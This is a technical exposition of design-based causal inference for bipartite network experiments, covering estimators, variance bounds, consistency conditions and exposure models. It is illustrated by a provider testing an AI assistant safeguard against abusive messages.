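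The Hájek estimator has a small bias because its denominators vary from one assignment to the next. It is also undefined when no third party has all its users treated or none has all its users in control, which happens in six of the sixteen assignments here. In the other ten, its estimates average −2.14 instead of −2.5. They range from −6.5 to +1.2, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimates for the same ten range from −15.5 to +7, so the Hájek estimator is much more stable despite its bias.

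*Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* shows that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased at any sample size, and that the Hájek estimator's bias disappears as the sample grows. Lu and colleagues chose the Hájek estimator because it performs better in finite samples. They simulated experiments with 1,500 treatment units, 5,000 outcome units and a maximum degree of five. In three scenarios with true effects of 0.221, 0.256 and 0.355, the estimates averaged 0.223, 0.255 and 0.358 over 1,000 runs. The weights mattered in the third scenario because the effect grew with degree. In a simulation based on a real map of 228 power plants and 795 pollution monitors, the estimates averaged −1.251, against a true effect of −1.266. However, no monitor on that map was linked to more than two plants, which is close to the easiest case for a bipartite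 experiment.

The choice between the Hájek and Horvitz–Thompson estimators can depend on whether people with many senders suffer more harm or less. Khan and Ugander cite the conventional advice to prefer Hájek when outcomes tend to be larger for units less likely to enter the data. This probably describes abusive messages, since people with many senders are the least likely to have senders who all share one treatment, and are likely to suffer most. If they suffered least, perhaps because many were public figures whose staff read their messages, Horvitz–Thompson might do better.

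For rare harms, the choice between the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators makes little difference. In Khan and Ugander's large-sample formulas, which assume that units enter the data independently, the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator depends on the square of each outcome, while the variance of the Hájek estimator depends on the square of each outcome's distance from a mean. If one person in 10,000 suffers harm, that mean is so close to zero that the two variances are almost the same.

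### Why the method needs no model of harm

The proof of unbiasedness needs only a complete graph and the known chances a_i and b_i. It doesn't depend on what happens to third parties whose users have mixed treatments. In the example, C's harm with user 2 treated and user 3 untreated could be 4, 8 or 20, and the estimates would still be +3 and +0.67.

An analyst who includes C is relying on a model that connects different potential outcomes, even if the model is unstated. The analyst might assume, for example, that C's harm under mixed treatment lies halfway between 4 and 8. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, call outcomes like C's harm under mixed treatment "nuisance" potential outcomes. Without a model that connects them, seeing one potential outcome provides no information about another, no matter how often the experiment reveals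 it.

Switching to another unbiased estimator doesn't remove the large weights either. Karwa and colleagues prove that the worst-case variance of any unbiased estimator grows with the inverse of the smallest chance of revealing a relevant outcome. For example, if the experiment reveals a person's outcome in only one assignment out of a thousand, an estimator that is right on average must give that outcome a thousand times its normal weight when it appears.

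Karwa and Airoldi (2026), in *Minimax designs and estimators for causal inference under network interference*, find conditions under which the worst-case error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator shrinks as fast as that of any estimator under the same randomisation. They also describe an exception, which a provider could easily run into if it first draws a high or low treatment rate for each region and then treats that share of the region's users. The analyst should use the rate drawn for a third party's region to calculate the probability that all of that third party's users share one treatment. If the analyst instead uses the probability averaged over the possible rates, the error depends on the number of regions, and adding people to each region barely reduces it.

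### When the estimate settles on the true effect

An estimator is consistent if its error tends to zero as the experiment grows. Ding explains that growth here has to mean more users, with the number of third parties growing along with them. Lu and colleagues prove that the Hájek estimator is consistent if harm has an upper limit and the graph meets two conditions:

- the highest degree, d_max, stays below a fixed number however large the experiment becomes;
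- the largest reach, r_max, becomes a negligible share of all third parties, so that r_max/n tends to zero.

Ding sums these up as no "super influenced" and no "super influencer". Both come from a bound in the proof. Apart from a denominator that settles at 1, the variance of the treated side is at most

M² × (1/p^d_max − 1) × d_max × r_max/n,

where M is the largest distance between any one person's harm and the mean. The last two factors appear because only third parties who share a user have related errors, and each shares a user with at most d_max × r_max people. The factor in brackets comes from the weights. With a fair coin, raising the highest degree from 3 to 10 makes the bound almost 500 times as large.

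Peer review meets the first condition. If a conference gives each paper four reviewers, an author who submits one paper has degree four, however many papers the conference receives. Most private individuals also hear from a limited number of users. Public figures are an exception, because a minister will hear from more users as the assistant becomes more popular. The condition also fails for a publisher whose articles the assistant summarises for millions of readers, and for a job applicant whose rivals include hundreds of users.

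This condition reflects a limit on what we can learn from the experiment. Karwa and Airoldi study separate groups whose members can all affect one another. If the provider assigns treatment without regard to the groups, each extra member per group roughly doubles the number of groups needed for the same accuracy. Giving everyone in a group the same treatment avoids this increase.

The second condition rules out accounts that contact a fixed share of everyone. Suppose a company uses one account to send automated messages to a tenth of the people on the list. The coin flip that assigns that account's treatment then determines which comparison group all of those people can be in, and a longer list doesn't help if the company still reaches a tenth of it. Such accounts are more plausible when AI agents can send messages in bulk than when people have to write every message themselves.

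In their slides, Lu and Shi check the conditions for power plants by assuming that each city is affected by at most its five nearest upwind plants within ten kilometres. Distance limits both degree and reach in that case, but it doesn't limit who can message whom.

Before assigning the safeguard, a provider can enforce the first condition by restricting the list to people with, say, at most five linked users. The estimate is then valid for those people but doesn't cover people with more linked users. The second condition is harder to enforce because the provider would have to leave out everyone the large account contacts.

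Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a particular trial is large enough. Suppose each person either suffers harm or doesn't, so M is at most 1. With a fair coin, a highest degree of 3, a largest reach of 20 and a million third parties, the bound on the standard deviation is about 0.02, which is 200 times the rate of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. The bound is very loose for rare harms, but the provider can't use the theorem alone to judge whether the trial is large enough.

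### What small trials cost

In the examples so far, each user has a 50% chance of treatment, but companies are often reluctant to give half their users an untested change. The table shows the share of third parties whose users are all treated when the provider treats less than half of its users.

| Users treated | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 32 |
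| 20% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |

If the provider treats 1% of users and each third party has three links, 97% of third parties have only untreated users, and one in a million has only treated users. In a trial with a million third parties, the analyst can expect to find one such person. That person has a weight of a million, so the estimated mean harm under full deployment is that person's harm. If no such person exists, which has a probability of roughly a third, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of mean harm under full deployment is zero, as if the safeguard prevented all harm, and the Hájek estimate is undefined.

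Detecting a fall from 1 to 0.8 victims in 10,000 requires about 3.5 million third parties in each group. If 1% of users are treated and each third party is linked to three users, the provider would need a list of 3.5 trillion people to find 3.5 million whose users were all treated.

Fewer third parties have all their users in one treatment group, too, when a provider enrols only some of its users and then splits them evenly. Kurennoy lists three reasons for partial enrolment: limiting the risk of a change, running several experiments at once, and reserving some users for long-term measurement. With an enrolment rate q, the chance that all of a third party's users are enrolled and treated falls from p^d to (qp)^d. If the provider enrols 20% of users and treats half of them, that chance is 1 in 1,000 for a third party with three users, compared with 1 in 8 under full enrolment. The chance that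 all of them are enrolled and untreated falls by the same factor, which matters if the unenrolled users are in other experiments. If the unenrolled users keep the current assistant, the analyst can count them as untreated, but this doesn't raise the chance that all of a third party's users are treated.

Deleting unenrolled users from the graph doesn't solve the problem. A recipient with one treated sender and two unenrolled ones would appear fully treated, even though two of the three senders lack the safeguard. In Kurennoy's simulations with 20% enrolment and a true effect of about 2, deleting unenrolled users gave estimates of only about a fifth of the true effect on two of the three graphs.

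Keeping the full graph and using the correct weights removes the bias in theory, but the estimates were extremely variable. On an artificial graph with degrees from one to ten, the typical error at 50% enrolment was about 16, eight times the effect. At 20% enrolment it was about 2, but only because the rare assignments with enormous weights hardly ever came up in 1,000 runs, which left most estimates close to zero. An analyst who always answered "no effect" would have the same error. The third graph linked viewers to the films they had rated, on average more than a hundred per viewer. No run produced a viewer whose films were all treated or all untreated, so the estimate was exactly zero every time, and variation between runs could not reveal the problem.

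## Variance and its conservative bounds

In the example with four users, the sixteen possible Horvitz–Thompson estimates range from −17 to +8.5, around a true effect of −2.5. A provider that runs the experiment sees only one of them. It needs the estimator's variance to judge how far that estimate is likely to be from τ. Lu and colleagues derive a formula for the variance, but no experiment can estimate one part of it, so the provider has to estimate an upper bound on the variance instead.

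### How shared users create variance

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate adds up fixed harms with random weights, T_i/a_i on the treated side and U_i/b_i on the untreated side. Its variance therefore depends on how the weights of different people vary together. Let s_ij be the number of users linked to both i and j, so s_ii is i's degree.

- **Two treated weights.** Third parties i and j both enter the treated side if every user linked to either of them is treated. They have d_i + d_j − s_ij users between them, so the chance is p^(d_i + d_j − s_ij). Dividing by a_i × a_j leaves p^(−s_ij), and subtracting 1, the product of the two average weights, gives a covariance of p^(−s_ij) − 1.
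- **Two untreated weights.** The same steps give (1 − p)^(−s_ij) − 1.
- **One of each.** If i and j share a user, i cannot have only treated users while j has only untreated ones. T_i U_j is then always zero, and the covariance is −1. If they share no user, their weights depend on separate coin flips and the covariance is 0.

These covariances fill three n × n matrices. Λ1 holds the treated ones and Λ0 the untreated ones. Λτ has a 1 for each pair that shares a user and a 0 for every other pair, with the sign reversed because the estimator subtracts the untreated side. The variance is

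v = n⁻² [Y(1)′Λ1Y(1) + Y(0)′Λ0Y(0) + 2Y(1)′ΛτY(0)]

Here Y(1) lists everyone's harm under full deployment and Y(0) lists it under no deployment. Y(1)′Λ1Y(1) is the sum, over all pairs i and j, of Y_i(1) times Y_j(1) times the entry of Λ1 for i and j. After multiplying by n⁻², the first term is v1, the variance of the estimated treated mean, and the second is v0, the variance of the estimated untreated mean. The third comes from the covariance between these two estimates.

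In the example, with a fair coin, the entry in Λ1 is 1 for a pair that shares one user and 3 for a pair that shares two. The diagonal of Λ1 contributes 1×2² + 3×3² + 3×4² + 1×1² = 80. A and B share a user, as do B and C, which adds 36. So v1 is 116/16 = 7.25. Every harm is twice as large without the safeguard, so v0 is four times v1, or 29. The third term is 16.5. The total is 52.75, so the standard error is about 7.3, almost three times the effect.

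All three matrices depend only on the graph and on p, so a provider can compute them before the trial. This is a useful check on a small trial. For example, if 1% of users are treated, the diagonal entry of Λ1 for someone with three linked users is 999,999.

The Hájek estimator has the same formula in large samples, except that we subtract the population mean from each outcome first. The error in its treated mean is

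Σ_i T_i (Y_i(1) − μ1)/a_i, divided by Σ_i T_i/a_i,

where μ1 is the true mean under full deployment. In a large trial, the denominator is close to n, so what remains is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of centred outcomes. Centring reduces the formula's value in the example from 52.75 to 4.9. The true variance over the ten assignments for which the Hájek estimate exists is 7.3, so the large-sample formula is too optimistic with only four users.

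### Ordinary trials and cluster trials as special cases

If each third party has one linked user and no two share one, only the diagonal entries remain. The formula becomes

v = n⁻² p(1 − p) Σ_i [Ỹ_i(1)/p + Ỹ_i(0)/(1 − p)]²,

where Ỹ is the centred outcome. This is the formula for an ordinary randomised experiment that goes back to Neyman's work in 1923. The January 2025 draft by Lu and colleagues and Ding's later slides print a minus sign between the two fractions, but their own general formula gives a plus. The minus sign would also imply that a safeguard with no effect on anyone, tested with a fair coin, has an estimate with no variance at all.

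If each third party has one linked user but users reach several people, the design is a cluster trial. We then add up the bracket over everyone linked to a user before squaring:

v = n⁻² p(1 − p) Σ_k [Σ_{i linked to k} (Ỹ_i(1)/p + Ỹ_i(0)/(1 − p))]².

Squaring each user's sum matters for abuse, because one user may target many people. Ten equally harmed victims contribute ten units to the sum over k if each was targeted by a different user, but a hundred if the same user targeted them all. A trial in which a few users cause most of the harm is therefore much less precise than one would expect from the number of victims.

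### The term that no experiment reveals

The third term multiplies i's harm under full deployment by j's harm under no deployment, for every pair that shares a user, including each person paired with themselves. The experiment can't reveal any of these products, because the provider would have to both treat the shared user and leave that user untreated. The experiment could reveal both harms for pairs that share no user, but Λτ is zero for those pairs.

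Suppose each recipient hears from one user, no two share a user, and a fair coin assigns the safeguard. Half the recipients would suffer harm with the safeguard on, and half would with it off. If the same people would suffer harm in both conditions, the variance is 1/n. If the safeguard protects everyone who would otherwise suffer harm and harms everyone else, the large-sample variance is zero. In both cases, the provider would find that about half of each group suffered harm.

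*Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* points out that the same difficulty affects network experiments in general. Repeating the experiment on more people doesn't help, because the missing products would still be unobserved. Stronger assumptions about how harm responds to exposure can make it possible to estimate the variance without bias.

### Two upper bounds

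Lu and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here says that a correlation can't be stronger than −1 or 1. The third term is largest when the treated and untreated means have a correlation of −1, so that one is too high whenever the other is too low. This gives

v ≤ (√v1 + √v0)².

Both v1 and v0 contain only products that some assignment reveals, so the provider can estimate them separately.

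The other bound comes from Aronow and Samii, who developed it for interference in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013). It uses the fact that 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any two numbers, since (a − b)² is never negative. If we apply this to each hidden product, only squares remain:

v ≤ v1 + v0 + n⁻² Σ_i c_i [Y_i(1)² + Y_i(0)²],

where c_i is the number of third parties who share at least one user with i, including i. An assignment that gives all of i's users the same treatment reveals one of these squares. *A Unified Theory of Regression Adjustment for Design-based Inference* (2018) treats the Aronow–Samii bound as a benchmark because it is available for any design that can estimate the effect at all.

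In the example, c_i is 2 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D.

| | v1 + v0 | Third term or its replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 36.25 | 16.5 | 52.75 |
| Aronow–Samii bound | 36.25 | 21.25 | 57.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz bound | 36.25 | 29 | 65.25 |

### Which bound is tighter

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is looser here because B and C each have two linked users. Extra linked users increase the entries of Λ1 and Λ0 but leave those of Λτ at 1, so the two means become less correlated while the bound still allows for perfect correlation. With a fair coin, a common degree d and no users shared between people, the correlation is at most 1/(2^d − 1) in magnitude, which is 1 at degree 1, 1/3 at degree 2 and 1/7 at degree 3. The Aronow–Samii bound replaces the hidden products using Λτ alone, so higher degrees don't increase the replacement unless they also create more overlap.

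At degree 1 without overlap, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is always at least as tight as the Aronow–Samii bound. Cauchy–Schwarz replaces the third term with 2n⁻²√(Σ_i Y_i(1)² × Σ_i Y_i(0)²), while Aronow–Samii replaces it with n⁻²(Σ_i Y_i(1)² + Σ_i Y_i(0)²). The second expression is at least as large as the first because 2ab ≤ a² + b².

Overlap changes the comparison again, especially for rare harms. If person i is harmed and person j is not, the product of their harms is zero, but the sum of the squared harms is not. The Aronow–Samii bound therefore adds a positive term for every person who shares a user with a victim, even if that person was unharmed.

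In the trial described earlier, 28 million third parties are each linked to three users, each user has a reach of 20, and a fair coin decides each user's assignment. The safeguard reduces the number of victims from 2,800 to 2,240. We assume that no two people share more than one user, no two victims share any, and everyone harmed with the safeguard would also have been harmed without it. Then c_i is 1 + 3×19 = 58 for everyone.

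| | Variance, relative to the truth | Standard error, relative to the truth | Third parties needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 1 | 1 | 28 million |
| Cauchy–Schwarz bound | 1.8 | 1.3 | 42 million |
| Aronow–Samii bound | 8.2 | 2.9 | 149 million |

*On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) cautions that this type of bound can be very loose, and it clearly is for rare harms and users with a wide reach. For the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is never more than 2(v1 + v0), and the true variance is at least v1 + v0 when no outcome is negative. In that case, the bound is at most twice the true variance, so the standard error is at most 41% too large. This limit doesn't carry over to the Hájek estimator, because centred outcomes can make the third term negative.

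### Estimating a bound from one experiment

To estimate v1 for the Hájek estimator, Lu and colleagues use pairs of people on the treated side and weight each pair by the inverse of its chance of appearing:

v̂1 = n⁻² Σ_ij T_i T_j (Y_i − μ̂1)(Y_j − μ̂1)(Λ1)_ij / p^(d_i + d_j − s_ij),

where μ̂1 is the Hájek estimate of the treated mean. They estimate v0 in the same way from untreated pairs, and the variance estimate is (√v̂1 + √v̂0)². A pair is harder to observe than a person. If two people have three linked users each and share one, all five users must be treated for the pair to count, which has a chance of 1 in 32 with a fair coin. The variance estimate can therefore be less reliable than the effect estimate.

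The Horvitz–Thompson version leaves out the centring. In the example, if users 1 and 2 are treated, v̂1 is 10.25 and v̂0 is 0.5, so the estimated Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 15.3. The estimated Aronow–Samii bound is 19. Both are far below the true variance of 52.75.

Both bounds are valid, but an estimate of an upper bound can be too low. Across the sixteen assignments, the Aronow–Samii estimates average exactly 57.5, yet ten of them are below the true variance. The Cauchy–Schwarz estimates average only 40.6 because the square roots bias them downward. For example, if no third party has only treated users, v̂1 is zero, and so is the estimated bound's covariance term. This bias disappears in large trials, so the Cauchy–Schwarz estimate is conservative in them, but the provider can't rely on that in small trials.

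The same problem affects a trial that treats 1% of users and finds no third party with only treated users. The provider would report a very narrow interval around a number that contains no information about full deployment. The provider can avoid this by checking, before looking at outcomes, how many third parties have only treated users and how much weight the largest few carry.

Lu and colleagues show that, as the trial grows, their estimate settles on the bound, which equals the true variance only if

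Ỹ(1)′ΛτỸ(0) = √[Ỹ(1)′Λ1Ỹ(1)] × √[Ỹ(0)′Λ0Ỹ(0)].

For people with one linked user each and no overlap, this means that everyone's centred harm under full deployment is the same positive multiple of their centred harm under no deployment. A safeguard that prevents exactly two messages per person meets this condition, as does one that halves everyone's harm. In a cluster trial, the condition applies to each cluster's total. When people have more linked users, the condition no longer guarantees that the bound is exact. In the four-user example, the safeguard halves everyone's harm, but the bound is still 24% too large.

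### When the estimate follows a normal curve

The usual 95% confidence interval is τ̂ ± 1.96√v̂. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, and a central limit theorem gives conditions under which the distribution of possible estimates approaches a normal one as the trial grows. Besides the conditions for consistency, Lu and colleagues require the graph to be sparse in a further sense. No user may share linked third parties with more than a fixed number of other users, however large the trial becomes.

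A limit on third parties' degree doesn't guarantee this. If each recipient hears from three users, someone who writes to 20 recipients is connected to at most 40 other users, but someone who writes to 10,000 may be connected to 20,000. Distance again keeps the number of connections small for power plants but not for messages. Ding writes in the slides that the number may grow slowly, and that other estimands and estimators may be necessary where the condition is unreasonable.

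The proof reveals the users' coin flips one at a time. Each flip changes the estimate by an amount that averages zero given the earlier flips. Sums of such changes approach a normal distribution if their total variance stabilises and no single change dominates. The theorem therefore also requires the variance to be large enough relative to any one user's influence.

The January 2025 draft expressed this by requiring v to shrink at the same rate as r_max/n, the largest reach as a share of all third parties. That is awkward if one user has a much larger reach than everyone else, because r_max may then be far from typical. Lu and colleagues revised the paper in April 2025, and Ding's slides from that July give a different requirement:

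m^(−1/2) × (r_max/n)^(−2) × v → ∞.

One coin flip can move the estimate by roughly r_max/n, so v must become much larger than √m(r_max/n)². If average reach stays constant and v shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the largest reach must grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of users. In a trial with sixteen times as many users, the largest reach should be less than twice as large.

Rare harms make v small too. The estimate's distribution may be close to normal if each comparison group has several hundred victims, harmed by different users. With three victims, it can take only a few values, and an interval based on 1.96 standard errors has little justification.

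*Randomization Tests for Bipartite Experiments* offers an alternative that doesn't depend on large samples. If the safeguard affected nobody, every outcome would have been the same under any assignment, so the analyst can redraw the coin flips many times, recalculate the estimate with the observed outcomes, and count how often it is at least as extreme as the original estimate. For hypotheses that fix only some outcomes, the test uses a chosen group of third parties and a restricted set of assignments. The conclusion is narrower, because rejecting the claim that the safeguard affected nobody doesn't show that it reduced harm on average.

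### How the intervals perform in simulations

Lu and colleagues also used the two sets of simulations described earlier to test their intervals. In the first of the three scenarios with 5,000 outcome units, where the average effect was the same for everyone, the estimate's standard error was 0.059, but the average estimated standard error was 0.086. The 95% intervals contained the true effect in 99.7% of runs in that scenario, and in 98.8% and 99.6% in the other two.

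Intervals wide enough to almost always contain the true effect also make it harder to detect. In the first scenario, 82.3% of the runs detected the effect, compared with about 97% if the analyst had known the true standard error.

On the power-plant map, coverage was 98.2%. Lu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.136 and an average estimated standard error of 0.227, but these numbers appear to be variances. If 0.227 were a standard error, the average estimate of −1.251 would be more than five standard errors from zero and nearly every run should have detected an effect, yet the reported power is 80.6%. The square roots, 0.37 for the true standard error and 0.48 for the estimated one, fit that power. If these are the correct values, the estimated standard error was about 29% too large, rather than the 67% implied by the reported figures.

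The outcomes in both sets were simulated, so the results test the statistics under known conditions. Neither set included rare harms or users with extreme reach, the conditions most likely to cause trouble for a provider.

### Adjusting for earlier information

A provider often knows something about third parties before the trial, such as how much abuse they received last month or how many users write to them. Lu and colleagues adjust for such covariates by replacing each treated outcome Y_i with Y_i − β1X_i and each untreated outcome with Y_i − β0X_i. They centre X_i so that it averages zero over everyone on the list, so the adjustment doesn't change the quantity being estimated. With well-chosen coefficients, it removes part of the chance difference between the treated and untreated groups.

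Choosing the coefficients takes more care than in an ordinary trial. The usual approach is a regression that makes each person's remaining error as small as possible. Wang and Li (2026) note in *Covariate Adjustment Cannot Hurt* that this can increase the variance under interference, because the smaller errors may vary together more. Suppose two recipients share their only user and have errors of +1 and −1. The errors cancel, so that user adds nothing to the variance of the treated mean. If a regression changes both errors to +0.6, each is smaller, but they sum to 1.2 instead of cancelling.

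Lu and colleagues instead choose β1 and β0 to minimise the estimator's variance. The variance contains the hidden third term, but the provider can still estimate how much an adjustment reduces the variance. When we expand the adjusted third term, the only hidden part is Ỹ(1)′ΛτỸ(0), which is also in the unadjusted variance and cancels when we subtract one variance from the other. Every other part contains a covariate, which the provider knows for everyone. In large samples, the best adjustment can't increase the true variance.

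An adjustment that reduces the true variance may still widen the confidence interval, because the interval depends on the upper bound. Suppose v1 and v0 are both 4 and the third term is 6, so the true variance is 14 and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 16. An adjustment that raises v1 and v0 to 4.5 each and removes the third term would reduce the true variance to 9 but raise the bound to 18, so the provider would report a wider interval for a more accurate estimate.

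Ding says that this rarely happens, and suggests that an analyst could minimise the variance while requiring the estimated variance to fall too, although this is harder to implement. In slides for Ding's research group, Lu and Shi say that only their simulations support the reduction in estimated variance. The gains from adjustment were modest. In the first scenario, it reduced the true standard error from 0.059 to 0.055 and the estimated standard error from 0.086 to 0.080, which raised the power from 82.3% to 89.3%. On the power-plant map, it raised the power from 80.6% to 86.3%, but the average estimate moved from −1.251 to −1.202, slightly further from the true −1.266.

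### Tighter bounds

Different inequalities give different bounds, so an analyst can look for a better one. Harshaw, Middleton and Sävje (2021), in *Optimized variance estimation under interference and complex experimental designs*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. They call a bound inadmissible if another estimable bound is never larger and is smaller for some outcomes.

They illustrate this with two students in the same group of friends, one of whom is randomly assigned an anti-bullying intervention. The estimate is the treated student's outcome minus the other's. Suppose the first student's outcome is 2 if treated and 4 if not, and the second student's is 3 if treated and 6 if not. The estimate is then −4 or −1, with a variance of 2.25. The Aronow–Samii bound on this variance is 36.75. The average squared estimate is a simpler bound, because a variance can't exceed it, and here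 it is only 8.5. This simpler bound is at least as tight whatever the students' outcomes, so the Aronow–Samii bound is inadmissible in this experiment.

No single bound is best for every set of outcomes, so Harshaw and colleagues let the analyst specify which outcomes are plausible. Among the bounds that are valid for all outcomes, a computer then finds the one with the least excess for those the analyst specified. In the four-user example, a guess can help without having to be correct. For any positive number c, 2ab ≤ ca² + b²/c. If the provider expects the safeguard to halve harm, it can choose c = 2, which reduces the bound from 57.5 to 53.25, close to the true value of 52.75. If it wrongly expects the safeguard to double harm and chooses c = ½, the bound rises to 72.4, which is looser than necessary but still valid.

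Harshaw and colleagues tested their method on data from an anti-bullying experiment in 56 US schools, using 2,906 well-connected students. With synthetic outcomes, the Aronow–Samii estimator overstated the variance by 405% on average, while the optimised estimators overstated it by less than 12% and gave confidence intervals less than half as wide. With outcomes taken from the real data, the overstatements were 278% and about 76%, and the intervals were about 32% narrower. The synthetic case was favourable because the covariates predicted the outcomes well and the targeted bounds used nearly the right model.

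The provider has to choose its bound before it sees the outcomes. Estimated bounds vary by chance, so picking the smallest one afterwards can make the interval too narrow. Earlier data or a pilot study can safely guide the choice. The optimisation is also hard to scale, because it uses a matrix with a row for each potential outcome that enters the estimate. A million third parties would need two million rows, compared with about 6,000 for the students, so a provider would have to divide the problem up or exploit the many zeros in a sparse graph.

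Park and Wager (2026), in *Neyman Jackknife*, give a variance estimate that is conservative on average and does not require a separate bound for each estimator. The analyst leaves out some users' treatments, drops every third party linked to those users, recalculates the estimate and records how much it changes. The analyst repeats this for different sets of users, then scales up the average squared change to get the variance estimate. The method covers bipartite experiments and works for any estimator that can be recalculated this way.

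The tightness of the bound depends on how the analyst fills in the contributions of the people dropped. In the four-user example, leaving out one user at a time and counting the dropped people's contributions as zero gives an average of 88.1, worse than either of the earlier bounds. Park and Wager recommend predicting the missing contributions from the remaining people, with covariates if available. They also note that leaving out larger sets of users tends to bring the ideal version of the bound closer to the true variance, but leaves fewer people to base the predictions on.

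Covariates can tighten the variance bound as well as make the estimate more precise. *Sharp bounds for variance of treatment effect estimators in the finite population* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the distributions of treated and untreated outcomes among people with similar covariates, which limits the possible joint distributions of the two potential outcomes. It proves that no bound using the same information can be tighter. The result is for trials without interference, so it would apply to recipients who each hear from one user and share that user with nobody else. Wang and Li also offer a less conservative variance estimator for sparse networks, but they limit how many users' treatments can combine to affect one person.

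A provider can also reduce the variance before the trial starts by rerandomising, which means drawing assignments repeatedly until the treated and untreated groups have similar covariates. In *Rerandomization under Interference*, Yuan, Li and Li (2026) prove that if dependence between people is limited, rerandomising doesn't make the estimate less precise in large samples, even when the analyst doesn't know the exact form of interference. They also adapt the variance estimate to the restricted set of assignments, which often makes it much tighter. Their result concerns the average effect of a person's own treatment, so it doesn't directly cover τ. A provider that used rerandomisation with inverse-probability weighting would have to recalculate a_i and b_i, because the accepted assignments no longer come from independent coin flips.

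## Assuming that harm changes in proportion to exposure

If a third party is linked to ten users and a fair coin decides whether each user is treated, the chance that all ten get the same treatment is 1 in 512. Inverse-probability weighting discards every third party whose users got mixed treatments. To use them, the analyst needs an assumption about how harm under mixed treatment relates to harm under full deployment and under none. The simplest assumption is that harm changes in proportion to exposure, so the harm to someone with half their users treated is halfway between those two levels.

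### A straight line for each third party

Harshaw and colleagues, in their paper on bipartite experiments, write this assumption as

Y_i = α_i + β_i x_i,

where x_i is person i's exposure, calculated with link weights that add up to 1. The intercept α_i is the person's harm when no user has the safeguard, and the slope β_i is the change in harm as exposure goes from 0 to 1. Full deployment gives everyone an exposure of 1 and no deployment gives everyone 0, so the effect on person i is β_i, and τ is the average slope.

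This equation combines two kinds of assumption that Karwa and colleagues distinguish. The first, an exposure mapping, specifies which assignments give a person the same outcome. If only the share of treated users matters, a recipient with ten equally weighted users has 11 potential outcomes instead of 1,024. The second, an outcome model, restricts how those 11 values are related. Here they lie on a straight line, so an intercept and a slope describe them all.

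The model places no limit on how much the lines can differ between people. A safeguard might spare one recipient twenty messages a month, have no effect on another and make things worse for a third. Harshaw and colleagues call the model completely unrestrictive in this respect, because one person's line provides no information about anyone else's. They still consider it a strong model, because it requires each person's response to be an exactly straight line.

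The assumption that harm changes in proportion to exposure is awkward for harms that either happen or don't. Suppose a recipient linked to two users would receive a threat if neither user had the safeguard and no threat if both did. If only one user had it, the assumption implies half a threat. Kurennoy avoids this problem by applying the assumption to expected harm, so treating one of the two users would halve the recipient's risk. The drawback is that the outcomes are then random, as well as the assignment of users to the safeguard.

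### Why partly exposed people now count

Each person provides a single observation, and nobody can draw a line through one point. But the analyst needs only the average slope, and Harshaw and colleagues estimate it with the exposure-reweighted linear (ERL) estimator:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i Y_i (x_i − E[x_i]) / Var(x_i)

Each person's harm, Y_i, gets a positive weight if their exposure, x_i, is above its expected value and a negative weight if it is below. Under the assumption that harm changes in proportion to exposure, Y_i = α_i + β_i x_i. When this is multiplied by x_i − E[x_i], the α_i term averages zero because x_i − E[x_i] does. The remaining term, β_i x_i (x_i − E[x_i]), averages β_i Var(x_i), so dividing by the variance leaves β_i.

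Suppose a recipient has three linked users and would get 9 abusive messages a month with no safeguard and 3 with full deployment. A fair coin flip for each user determines whether they get the safeguard.

| Treated users | Chance | Messages | ERL weight | Inverse-probability weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 9 | −6 | −8 |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 5 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 3 | +6 | +8 |

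With either method, multiplying messages by weights and averaging over the four rows gives −6, the true effect. The variance is 480 for ERL and 684 for inverse-probability weighting.

With equal link weights and a fair coin, the ERL weight is twice the number of treated users minus twice the number of untreated ones. Its absolute value is at most 2d, whereas the inverse-probability weight is 2^d whenever it isn't zero. The last two columns below show how many third parties a provider would need to detect a fall in harm from 1 in 10,000 to 0.8 in 10,000 with 80% power, if each person's risk changes in proportion to exposure. These sample sizes, like the earlier ones, don't account for shared users.

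| Degree | Largest inverse-probability weight | Largest ERL weight | Needed with inverse-probability weighting | Needed with ERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 million | 7 million |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 million | 14 million |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 28 million | 21 million |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 113 million | 35 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.6 billion | 71 million |

The two methods are identical when nobody has more than two links, because a person linked to one treated and one untreated user gets an ERL weight of zero. The earlier example with four users met this condition, so ERL would give the same highly variable estimates there. With 10 links per person, ERL reduces the required number of people by a factor of about 50.

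The gain is even larger in small trials. If the provider treats 1% of users and each third party is connected to three users, ERL would need about 550 million third parties, while inverse-probability weighting would need more than a trillion.

Doudchenko and colleagues warn that naive estimators, such as a single ordinary regression of harm on exposure, can be biased. Suppose half of all recipients have one linked user and a slope of −1, while the other half have four linked users and a slope of −4, so τ is −2.5. If a fair coin assigns each user's treatment, exposure varies four times as much among recipients with one linked user. The regression therefore gives them four times the weight and estimates τ as −1.6. ERL avoids this by dividing by each person's own exposure variance.

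The link weights matter too. With equal weights, the ERL estimate is a sum over links, in which user j contributes

Y_i (z_j − p) / (p(1 − p)),

where z_j is 1 if user j is treated and 0 otherwise. Wang and Li note that each such term is an unbiased estimate of that user's separate contribution. ERL with equal weights is therefore correct whenever harm is additive, even if one sender causes nearly all of it.

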